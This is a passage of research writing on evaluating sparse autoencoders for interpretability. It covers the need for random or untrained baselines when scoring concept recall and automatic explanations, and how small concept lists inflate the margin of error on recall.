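Concept recall also needs a control, because a larger set of random latents is more likely to contain a good match by chance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matching scores rose steadily with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Automatic explanation scores need a control too, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 could score well despite having few stable latents.

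Recall is less precise when the list of concepts is short. If the 32 London boroughs were a random sample of similar concepts, finding 60% of them would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 1,000 concepts, the margin would be about 3 points. Overall recall can look good even when nearly all the misses are rare concepts. Measuring recall separately for common and rare concepts would reveal this, but it would need a list of at least 1,000 concepts.
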